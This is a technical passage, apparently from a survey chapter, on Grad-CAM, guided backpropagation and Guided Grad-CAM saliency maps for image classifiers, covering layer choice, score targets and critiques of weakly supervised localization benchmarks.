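The formula can be applied at any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different depths of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that the maps located the cat progressively worse in shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps were correct throughout the last group of blocks, which share one grid size, but failed to find the right animal in earlier groups. They changed little between most neighboring layers and much more where the grid size changes. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers behaved similarly. These are judgments by eye on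 a few photographs, but they fit the way the method works. Channels in shallow layers respond to edges and textures, which occur on the cat, the dog and the sofa. An edge may support "tiger cat" in one place and count against it in another, but Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which can't represent both.

Shallow layers have finer grids, for example 56×56 instead of 7×7, and small objects may need them. An object that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho Z$ of a grid's $Z$ cells. A tumor covering 4% of a scan occupies about two cells of a 7×7 grid and about eight cells of a 14×14 grid. The brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the center of a cell, and a very small object can fall between the centers, in which case no choice of channel weights can place the peak on it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate from this geometry that one layer suffices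 if the object covers at least about four cells. They tested the estimate with their own variant of Grad-CAM on brain scans and ordinary photographs, and found that adding a finer layer stopped helping once objects covered somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. The finer layer raised the share of maps whose peak lay on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by one point for the largest. Thin objects can also be a problem for coarse grids. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network, it missed some bicycles, which they attributed to the 14×14 grid.

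Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, combine the layers by enlarging each layer's map and multiplying the maps pixel by pixel. The product is bright only where every map is bright, so the deep maps suppress the noise in the shallow ones. The product also omits any region that is missing from even one map.

In a ResNet, "the last convolutional layer" is ambiguous because a normalization step, the addition of a shortcut from an earlier layer and a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling. The proof above holds for the maps that enter the pooling, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have to agree only there. Cai compared the two places by multiplying each image by its map, which darkens the parts that the map leaves dark, and measuring the fall in the predicted class's probability. With ResNet-50, the average fall was 13.8% for maps taken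 just before the pooling and 16.9% for those taken at the last convolution. The smaller fall is weak evidence for the layer before the pooling, because those maps were also slightly larger and, as Domeniconi and colleagues note, a map that marks the entire image gets a perfect result on this measure.

The choice of layer mattered far more in Swin Transformers, networks that process an image as patches and exchange information between them through attention. Grad-CAM computed just before the pooling did much better than random channel weights on Cai's three main measures, but when Cai used an earlier layer in the same final block, it did not beat random weights.

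### Raw score or probability

Grad-CAM normally starts from the raw score, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that start from the probability. Two programs called Grad-CAM can therefore produce different maps for the same photograph and network. A raw-score map is affected by any quantity that the network adds equally to all class scores, while a probability map can fade when the network is nearly certain. Both problems carry over from CAM to networks with other heads. Cai's formula, which expresses the probability map as a weighted sum of differences between raw-score maps, holds for any head and any layer, because averaging a weighted sum of gradients gives the same weighted sum of their averages.

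Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and saw barely any difference from the probability itself. In exact arithmetic there can be none, since

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{P_c}\,\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

and scaling for display removes the common factor $1/P_c$. For the same reason, small gradients alone do not ruin a probability map, because scaling brightens a faint map. The serious failure comes when the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the class's own score drops out of the calculation.

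*Score-CAM* gives an example where probabilities work better than raw scores. The network classified a photograph of a dog and a cat as a dog. The map for "cat" covered both animals when the channel weights were based on raw scores, but only the cat when they were based on probabilities. Score-CAM does not use gradients, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that probabilities can cause when a network is confident. For Grad-CAM, raw scores are the safer default, as Lerma and Lucas advise. A user who wants to know why the network scored "cat" above "dog" can use the difference $S_{\text{cat}} - S_{\text{dog}}$ as the target. As with CAM, any shift shared by both scores cancels out, and the gradient of the difference does not shrink as the network becomes more certain.

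### Captions and answers to questions

Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to study networks that combine images with language, where CAM does not apply.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" begins its captioning experiments with neuraltalk2, a program that encodes a photograph with VGG-16 and passes the result to an LSTM, a network that produces text one word at a time. The paper takes the log-probability of the whole caption as the target and backpropagates it through the LSTM to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. A caption's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the map before the ReLU is the sum of one map per word. For a caption that mentions a man and a pizza, the map marks both but not a woman standing nearby, whom the caption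 does not mention.

The caption can also come from another source, such as DenseCap, a program that draws boxes in a photograph and describes the contents of each. Selvaraju and colleagues used neuraltalk2 to compute a map for each of three DenseCap descriptions. The maps matched DenseCap's boxes, although neuraltalk2 had learned only from captions of whole photographs.

In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question and typically picks one of 1,000 answers. Each answer has a score, so Grad-CAM can produce a map for each. Selvaraju and colleagues showed a network a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what color it was. The map for "red" marked the lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Other maps revealed that a network had reached a good answer without a sound basis. When asked what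 a person was hitting, one network answered "Tennis ball", but its map did not mark the ball. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that it had guessed from the context.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared such maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the average rank correlation was 0.136, on a scale where 1 means that two maps rank the positions in the same order and values near 0 mean that the maps are unrelated. They took this as a sign that these networks are surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions without any training on locations. The correlation is above chance but low, and most of the ordering in the two kinds of map does not agree. It also can't separate the quality of the maps from the behavior of the network. If people look at a ball but the network answers from the context, a perfect map of the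 network's evidence would correlate poorly with human attention.

The range of targets has continued to grow. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on these methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. Their list of targets includes the boxes of object detectors, the similarity between an image and a text, and feature vectors that belong to no class.

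### Regions that count against a class

The final ReLU removes every region that lowers the target score. To see these regions, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The remaining steps stay the same. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat's weights become $(-0.5, 0.25)$, and the map after the ReLU is

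$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The resulting map marks the dog. It contains the values that the ReLU removed from the ordinary cat map, with their sign reversed, so the two maps together contain everything in the grid before the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it marks should make the network more confident in the class. In the example, removing the activations at the bottom right raises the cat score from 1.5 to 2.

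With raw scores, however, this interpretation can fail. Adding $(-3, 0)$ to the weights of both classes leaves every probability unchanged but turns the cat's weights in the linear layer into $(-1, -1)$. The negated-gradient map for "cat" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which marks the cat more strongly than the dog. Removing the activations at the top left would indeed raise the cat's raw score, from −1.5 to −0.5. But it would raise the dog's score much more, from −2.5 to 1.5, and the probability of "cat" would fall from 73% to 12%. For a negated-gradient map, the difference between two class scores is a better target, since it rises only when the network's preference for one class over the other does.

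## Adding pixel detail with guided backpropagation

VGG-16's last feature maps have 14×14 cells, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers a block of 16×16 pixels in a standard image. This resolution is enough to find a cat but not to separate the evidence in its stripes from the evidence in its ears, since several stripes can fit into one block and an ear may fill only one or two. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation image to combine Grad-CAM's class-discriminative regions with the detail of the older pixel-level methods. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

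### Three rules for passing a signal back through a ReLU

Plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all send a signal from the class score back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues compared plain gradients with deconvolution layer by layer and found that both treat convolutional and max pooling layers the same way and differ only at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation also differs from the other two only at the ReLUs.

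Let $x$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and let $R$ be the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose four ReLUs have inputs $x = (1, 2, -1, -3)$ and signals $R = (2, -1, 3, -2)$.

| Rule | Signal passed down | Result for the four units |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0]$ | (2, −1, 0, 0) |
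| Deconvolution | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$ | (2, 0, 3, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$ | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

The plain gradient, which is the true derivative, keeps the signals of the two units that were active on the forward pass, whether positive or negative. A unit with an input of −1 outputs zero and would still output zero if its input rose slightly, so that rise wouldn't affect the score.

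Deconvolution ignores the forward input and keeps every positive signal. It passes on the 3 at the third unit, although that unit was inactive, and drops the −1 at the second unit, which was active and lowered the score. Zeiler and Fergus used this rule because they wanted to reconstruct feature maps. They argued that a feature map is never negative after its ReLU, so its reconstruction shouldn't be either.

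Guided backpropagation applies both conditions, and only the first unit meets them. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation they were trying to visualize.

Springenberg and colleagues also had a practical reason for combining the rules. Deconvolution uses the same filters for every photograph and ignores which ReLUs were active, so below the output its only information about the particular photograph comes from max pooling, which records the position of each maximum. Without pooling layers, deconvolution shows average features and does not explain an individual image, according to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). Springenberg's network had no pooling layers, and deconvolution produced no sharp, recognizable structure for its higher layers. The guided rule gets the missing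 information about the photograph from the pattern of active ReLUs.

To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to the trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the recorded positions, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training could have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner images.

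### Evidence that the guided rule discards

The images are clean partly because the rule discards some of the evidence. Suppose a pixel with brightness $p$ feeds a unit $h = \max(1 - p, 0)$, and the cat score is $S = 5 - 2h$. At $p = 0.5$ the score is 4. Raising $p$ to 0.6 lowers $h$ to 0.4 and raises the score to 4.2, so the true gradient is 2. In guided backpropagation, the signal that reaches $h$ is −2. The rule blocks this signal because it is negative, so the pixel is zero in the resulting image even though brightening it in the input would raise the cat score.

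Guided backpropagation can also make the opposite error. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units with a weight of 1 each, and the score's gradient is 4 with respect to the first unit's activation and −6 with respect to the second's. The pixel's true gradient is −2, but guided backpropagation drops the −6 and gives the pixel a value of 4. The pixel then looks like evidence for the cat, although brightening it would lower the score.

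*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, states that a pixel stands out only if at least one path from it to the output has all its units active and all its derivatives positive. Evidence that works by suppressing a competing feature fails this condition. If a network recognizes a tiger cat partly because the animal's coat rules out other classes, that evidence can be missing from the visualization.

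### Multiplying the two images

Guided Grad-CAM runs two backward passes from the same class score. One is the usual Grad-CAM pass with plain gradients. The other uses the guided rule and continues to the pixels. Using the guided rule at every ReLU in both passes would make the Grad-CAM map less class-discriminative.

Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph. It gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cell values, so a pixel halfway between the centers of two cells with values 1 and 0 gets 0.5. If $U^c_p$ is the enlarged map for class $c$ at pixel $p$, and $B^c_p$ is the guided backpropagation image at that pixel, Guided Grad-CAM is

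$$G^c_p = U^c_p \, B^c_p.$$

The guided backpropagation image normally has a value for each of the three color channels, and the same $U^c_p$ multiplies all three.

For "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes but not the boxer. Selvaraju and colleagues also explained the class "toilet seat" in a photograph that included a dog. The resulting image left out the dog, although dogs are a common subject in ImageNet.

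They also tried deconvolution as the second factor and got similar results, but they chose guided backpropagation because its images were generally less noisy and deconvolution produced artifacts. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, saw a texture-like pattern in deconvolution images of a cat and proposed a cause. Deconvolution relies on max pooling to select the active units, but pooling still picks a unit when every unit in its window is inactive. Deconvolution can then send a signal through a unit that contributed nothing, whereas guided backpropagation blocks that signal.

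### What each factor contributes

A small example with invented values shows what each factor contributes. It assumes that the guided backpropagation image is the same for both classes, which is nearly true in practice.

| Pixel | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, "tiger cat" | Product, "tiger cat" | Grad-CAM, "boxer" | Product, "boxer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a stripe | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
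| Plain fur beside it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The dog's eye | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Changing the class moves the bright region from the cat to the dog, and this change comes entirely from Grad-CAM. It also fits the human studies, in which viewers could tell the explained class more often from Guided Grad-CAM than from guided backpropagation alone. But the stripe is eight times as bright as the fur beside it for both classes. The ratio between any two pixels $p$ and $q$ is

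$$\frac{G^c_p}{G^c_q} = \frac{U^c_p}{U^c_q} \cdot \frac{B^c_p}{B^c_q},$$

and for pixels close together the Grad-CAM ratio is nearly 1. If neighboring cells have the values 1 and 0.8, their centers lie 16 pixels apart, so the enlarged map changes by only 0.05 over four pixels. Grad-CAM can favor the cat's head over its flank if the two fall into different cells. It has no say in whether a stripe looks brighter than the fur next to it.

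Guided backpropagation therefore determines whether the stripes in the product mean anything for "tiger cat". In principle its detail could be specific to the class, since the backward pass starts from the class score. Nie and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. On average, this distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for plain gradients. Part of the gap may reflect noise, because two noisy pictures lie far apart whether or not they contain information about the class. But they also made a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda, which led the network to classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, and the guided backpropagation image stayed almost the same.

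*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the same weakness in a wider group of methods that modify the backward pass. On 200 images, they compared the picture for the correct class with the picture for a random class, using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical pictures. The methods with this weakness scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

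So the stripes would probably appear in the guided backpropagation image for "boxer" too, and Grad-CAM would only darken them. Selvaraju and colleagues described the stripes as important for predicting this variety of cat. That is plausible, but the picture isn't enough to show it, because the stripes are also among the sharpest edges in the photograph.

An edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness, would find such fine detail without any trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output with the pictures from several explanation methods. The pictures from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most, and these methods also failed the paper's tests of whether a picture depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, in which a viewer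 takes edges for an explanation because they often coincide with features the viewer expects to matter. Multiplying a Grad-CAM map by an edge detector's output would also give a striped cat for "tiger cat" and a dog's face for "boxer".

Guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues describe its images as a partial recovery of the photograph, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain. Patches without edges probably drop out in the first layer, and later layers remove others, including much of the background. But this filtering is largely the same for every class. A stripe that is bright in Guided Grad-CAM thus has an active path through the convolutional layers and lies in a region that Grad-CAM highlights for "tiger cat", but this doesn't show that the stripe itself raised the "tiger cat" score. Grad-CAM may highlight the region because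 of the ears, the shape of the head or the texture of the fur.

Convolutional networks can depend more on texture than on shape. Sixt and colleagues point to an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks classified a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Methods such as guided backpropagation tend to emphasize outlines, so they could show a crisp outline of a cat even if the network relied little on it.

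Sixt and colleagues observed a similar split between region and detail in a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which also sends a modified signal back to the pixels. This version uses a class-sensitive rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favors positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers could make whole regions brighter or darker but could not bring out different details within a region. Guided Grad-CAM has this limitation by design because it computes the region and the detail separately, whereas in the method Sixt and colleagues studied, it arises within one backward pass.

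Dark areas need the same caution, because the product is zero wherever either factor is zero. An evenly colored surface may disappear even if its color strongly supports the class and Grad-CAM marks it, so it helps to view the Grad-CAM map alongside the product. The brightness values also have no direct meaning, since they measure neither a contribution to the class score, as in CAM, nor the effect of a small change, as with a plain gradient.

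Guided Grad-CAM is therefore more useful for suggesting which features to test than for showing that the network relied on them. To find out whether the stripes mattered, one could smooth them away while leaving the ears and outline intact, then rerun the network and see how far the "tiger cat" score falls.

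## Measuring how well the maps locate objects

ImageNet supplies hand-drawn boxes around the objects in its validation photographs, which make it easy to check whether a map locates an object. Zhou et al. and Selvaraju et al. both ran this test. A map can pass it without being faithful to the network's decision. For example, it may highlight a cat when the network relied on the sofa under it.

### From a map to a box

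To turn a CAM map into a box, Zhou and colleagues keep every pixel whose value exceeds 20% of the map's maximum. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the largest connected region of these pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues do the same with Grad-CAM maps, but with a threshold of 15%.

The benchmark compares this box with the hand-drawn one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The box counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. A box that encloses the whole object but has twice its area only just passes, as does a box that covers exactly half of the object and nothing else.

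ImageNet's rule also requires the right class. The top-1 localization error allows one guess per photograph, and the top-5 error allows five, normally one box for each of the five highest-scoring classes. At least one guess must have both the right class and a correct box. A network can therefore lower its localization error by classifying better, even if its maps stay the same.

### CAM's results on ImageNet

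The table shows the errors that Zhou and colleagues measured on the validation set. The gradient rows use the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. To remove the effect of classification, the last column divides the share of photographs with both class and box correct by the share with the class correct.

| Network and map | Top-1 localization error (%) | Top-5 localization error (%) | Correct boxes among correctly classified photographs (%) |
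|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt with average pooling, CAM | 56.40 | 43.00 | 67.1 |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt with max pooling, CAM | 57.78 | 45.26 | 65.6 |
| GoogLeNet, original, CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 | 58.6 |
| GoogLeNet, gradient | 61.31 | 50.55 | 56.8 |
| VGG, rebuilt, CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 64.3 |
| VGG, gradient | 61.12 | 51.46 | 56.5 |
| AlexNet, rebuilt, CAM | 67.19 | 52.16 | 67.1 |
| AlexNet, gradient | 65.17 | 52.64 | 60.7 |

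With GoogLeNet, CAM's top-5 localization error is 43.0%, against 50.6% for the gradient method. With AlexNet, CAM's box is also right more often than the gradient method's when the predicted class is right. CAM's top-1 localization error is higher with AlexNet only because rebuilding the network made it a much worse classifier.

Average pooling has a top-5 error 2.3 points lower than max pooling. Part of this gap comes from classification, since the max-pooling version also classifies slightly worse. The difference in the last column is 1.5 points, so average pooling is only slightly better at locating objects. The finer grid mattered more. The original GoogLeNet classifies better than the rebuilt one, but its 7×7 map locates objects much worse than the rebuilt network's 14×14 map. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the resolution, though the rebuilt network also has a new convolutional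 layer and further training.

On the separate test set, the rebuilt GoogLeNet had a top-5 error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 37.1% by changing how they allocated the five guesses. They drew a tight and a loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes, one loose box for the third, and none for the fourth and fifth. They chose this rule because it had improved results on the validation set, where the correct boxes were known. The maps were unchanged, so the entire gain of 5.8 percentage points came from the selection of boxes.

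Zhou and colleagues called the result "surprisingly close" to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained with boxes, but AlexNet is a much weaker network. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%, more than ten points better than the tuned result and 16 points better than the plain one. They acknowledge that this gap is large.

### Grad-CAM against CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 with CAM on the rebuilt network. They also included c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability) in the comparison, which passes probabilities instead of gradients back through the network.

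| Method | Top-1 localization error (%) | Top-5 localization error (%) | Top-1 classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Gradient, original VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP, original VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM and CAM locate objects about equally well. Grad-CAM's top-1 localization error is 0.7 points lower than CAM's because it uses the original network, which is a better classifier, but its top-5 error is 1.3 points higher. Among correctly classified photographs, Grad-CAM's box is right in 62.5% of cases and CAM's in 64.3%. This doesn't show that CAM is the better locator, because the additional photographs that the original network classifies correctly may be harder. Using ten crops of each photograph instead of one reduced Grad-CAM's top-1 error from 59.65%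 to 56.51%, a larger change than the difference between the two methods.

### The pointing game

The pointing game tests localization without thresholds or boxes. The tester gives the method the correct class, finds the brightest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of that class. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts.

Selvaraju and colleagues objected that this version tests only classes that are present, so it can't penalize a method that marks a zebra when given the class "bird" and a photograph without birds. They computed maps for the network's top five predictions, whether or not those classes were present, and let each method reject a class if the map's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, a collection of photographs that typically show several objects,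 Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The score combines two abilities, pointing at objects and recognizing that a class is absent, and the overall figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

Pointing-game scores also depend heavily on object size. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the annotated box in 89.0% of photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. The boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average, so a random point would have hit about 44% of the time. On brain scans, where tumors covered an average of 3.3% of the image, Grad-CAM scored 19.9%. This is about six times the rate expected by chance, compared with about twice for the photographs.

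The pointing game and box overlap can also favor different maps. On the VOC photographs, the multi-layer method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had the highest pointing score, 94.7%, but its average IoU was only 26.1%, compared with 37.8% for Grad-CAM. They cut each map at half its maximum, so a concentrated map covered only part of a large box. For objects smaller than a tenth of the image, their method also had the highest IoU. The best method may therefore depend on whether a user needs one reliable point or the outline of an object.

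### Maps as seeds for segmentation

Segmentation networks normally learn from photographs in which someone has labeled every pixel. Class heat maps can provide starting labels with less work. A method called SEC (seed, expand and constrain) uses the brightest parts of the maps as seeds, a few pixels that probably belong to the class. It then trains the network to reproduce the seeds, expand them into regions of plausible size and end those regions at the edges of objects.

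SEC originally used CAM, and Selvaraju and colleagues replaced it with Grad-CAM. Their network missed some thin bicycles and labeled two people's faces but not their clothes. They suspect the map marked little besides the faces because these were the most distinctive evidence for "person". A map that marks only the face may be correct as an explanation, but as a seed it leaves out most of the body. Eshghi and colleagues describe newer methods that supplement the maps with large pretrained models. Some take outlines from SAM, a general segmentation model, and others use DINO, a model trained without labels, to determine which patches belong together.

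### What the threshold hides

From 2016 to 2019, several groups tried to make classifiers respond to whole objects instead of their most distinctive parts. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. ACoL and ADL erase the strongest regions during training so that the network has to use the rest. SPG trains the network with rough foreground masks derived from its own activations. Published results suggested rapid progress. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the share of photographs for which the predicted class and box were both correct rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with ADL.

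Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that much of this progress was an illusion. One reason was the threshold. Suppose a cat covers the first four cells of a row of five, and two methods produce these maps:

| | Face | Shoulder | Flank | Tail | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Map B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

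At a threshold of 20%, map A gives a box around the face, with an IoU of 0.25, and map B gives a perfect box. At 11%, both boxes are perfect. The maps rank the cells in the same order, so map A can match map B's boxes with a different threshold. In practice, Choe and colleagues found that the newer methods spread the brightness from a duck's face to its body, but the boxes were not much better when each method used its best threshold.

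They proposed to score each method at its own best threshold and to use only the map for the correct class, which removes the effect of classification. If $\text{BoxAcc}(\tau)$ is the share of photographs in which threshold $\tau$ produces a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the score is

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc} = \max_{\tau}\, \text{BoxAcc}(\tau).$$

The other reason was hidden supervision. These methods were supposed to learn from class labels alone, but researchers had chosen thresholds and other settings by looking at results on photographs with known boxes, sometimes from the test set. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of annotated photographs, separate from the test photographs, and tried 30 random settings for each.

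They argued that some such supervision is unavoidable because class labels do not always determine where the object is. Suppose 70% of the patches of water in a dataset come from photographs labeled "duck", but only 50% of the patches with webbed feet do, because geese have them too. A map that correctly reflects these associations will rank water above feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. A better formula for the map would not help with this problem, though adding photographs of water without ducks would.

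They tested each method on three architectures and three datasets: ImageNet, CUB and a selection from OpenImages with exact object outlines. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, repeated the comparison with stricter rules. They used the network from the end of training instead of the one that had located objects best during training. For boxes, they averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 (MaxBoxAccV2), and for CUB they switched from boxes to outlines. The table gives the average over all nine combinations of architecture and dataset.

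| Method | First evaluation | Extended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Bright spot at the image center | 52.3 | 50.5 |
| Simple network trained on the annotated photographs | 75.7 | 72.3 |

None of the five methods meaningfully outperformed CAM. The largest average gain was 0.2 points, and it disappeared in the extended evaluation. Scaling the maps by their maximum instead of their full range did not change the conclusion. HaS and ACoL did improve classification, by 2.8 and 2.3 points, which probably explains some of their earlier gains under ImageNet's combined rule.

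In the last two rows, a spot placed at the center of every image, with no network, comes within 14 points of CAM's score, and a simple network trained directly on the annotated photographs does much better than CAM. On CUB and OpenImages, one annotated photograph per class was enough for this network to beat CAM. For someone who only wants to find objects and can draw a few boxes, training a network on the boxes is a better use of them than tuning a heat map.

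The extended evaluation also compared CAM with pixel-level methods on OpenImages. CAM scored 60.5. Plain gradients scored 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2, even after heavy blurring had smoothed their maps into regions. The sharper detail of guided backpropagation did not help it find objects. Choe and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM separately, but these networks have the type of head for which Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the final ReLU.

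### Localization scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have adopted these recommendations only in part. *TeD-Loc* (2025) uses the data splits of Choe and colleagues and evaluates its maps at many thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) still draws its boxes at a fixed 35% of the maximum, but it also reports results across the whole range of thresholds, and its maps beat Grad-CAM's at every one. This is stronger evidence than a better result at a single threshold, because it implies that Region-CAM also does better when each method uses its own best threshold. The verdict on the methods of 2017 to 2019 therefore doesn't apply to every later method.

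The best threshold is also hard to find without annotated boxes. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which locates targets in radar images, got good boxes with a threshold at 45% of the maximum. At 30% the box included too much background, and the best value differed from image to image. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) suggests choosing thresholds and models using boxes from off-the-shelf programs that propose object regions. These noisy boxes led to results comparable to those with hand-drawn ones. *CLARiTy* (2025), a method for chest X-rays, instead openly uses annotated boxes to compare 15,390 settings of its box procedure for each type of finding.

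On chest X-rays, too, part of a localization score can come from position alone. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, kept the size of each predicted box but moved it to the image center, to a random place or by a fixed shift, then compared the original with the best of these controls. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings in one collection and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test can be passed. For an enlarged heart, which is always in about the same place, a fixed box was correct every time. Leaving out this finding lowered CAM's average score from 49.0% to 41.7%.

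Qiu also found that the threshold and the rule for drawing the box could each change a score by more than most published improvements. On DenseNet-121, the median CAM box had 5.9 times the area of the annotation, which limits its IoU to 0.17, and the median Grad-CAM box had 2.8 times. With DenseNet's head, the two methods give the same map before the final ReLU, so this difference probably comes from the ReLU, the scaling or the choice of layer, not from the channel weights.

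Changing how a network is trained can affect localization scores far more than changing the formula for the map. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026), an ordinary classifier of bird species scored 0.593 on MaxBoxAccV2 with Grad-CAM and 0.590 with Score-CAM. When training used bounding boxes to guide which evidence the classifier relied on, the scores rose to 0.728 and 0.734. Training the maps themselves to match the boxes raised Grad-CAM's score to 0.778.

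Eshghi and colleagues found no common standard in the 57 papers they reviewed, and they declined to compare scores from different protocols. Saying that one map locates objects better than another therefore means little unless both are tested with the same network, images and box rule, and with a threshold chosen fairly for each.

### The limit set by the grid

The grid's resolution limits how well a map can locate small objects, however well one chooses the weights and threshold. Suppose a 7×7 map has one bright cell and zeros elsewhere. After bilinear enlargement, the brightness falls to zero at the centers of the neighboring cells, so it stays above CAM's threshold of 20% of the maximum for 0.8 cells on either side of the bright cell's center. CAM therefore draws a box 1.6 cells wide, or 51 pixels in a standard image, which covers 5.2% of the image. An object covering less than 2.6% can't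 reach an IoU of 0.5 with this box, even if the bright cell is in the right place. On a 14×14 grid, the limit falls to about 0.7%.

The pointing game needs only one correct point, but it is similarly limited when the object is smaller than a grid cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured it on three kinds of brain tumor, using a network whose last grid had 8×8 cells.

| Tumor | Average share of the image (%) | Cells covered | Grad-CAM peaks inside the tumor (%) |
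|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.66 | 2.98 | 46.9 |
| Glioma | 3.86 | 2.47 | 9.4 |
| Pituitary tumor | 1.41 | 0.90 | 1.3 |

Pituitary tumors cover less than one grid cell of the Grad-CAM map, and the map's peak landed on them no more often than a random point would. The classifier still recognized them almost perfectly, so a classifier can be accurate even when its map fails to locate the object.

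The number of cells limits how precise a map can be, but it doesn't predict how precise the map will be. Gliomas cover nearly as many cells as meningiomas, yet Grad-CAM found them only a fifth as often. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the evidence the network uses. Meningiomas have sharp margins, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. The network may use this swelling even though it lies outside the annotated outline, in which case a map that correctly highlighted it would count as a miss.

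A finer grid raises the bound. A pituitary tumor covers 12.7 cells on a 30×30 layer, and adding this layer raised the score of the paper's own method on these tumors from 7.3% to 27.7%. That method gives each channel a different weight at each position. Adding the same layer to a method that, like Grad-CAM, uses one weight per channel lowered its score over all tumors from 20.5% to 18.7%.

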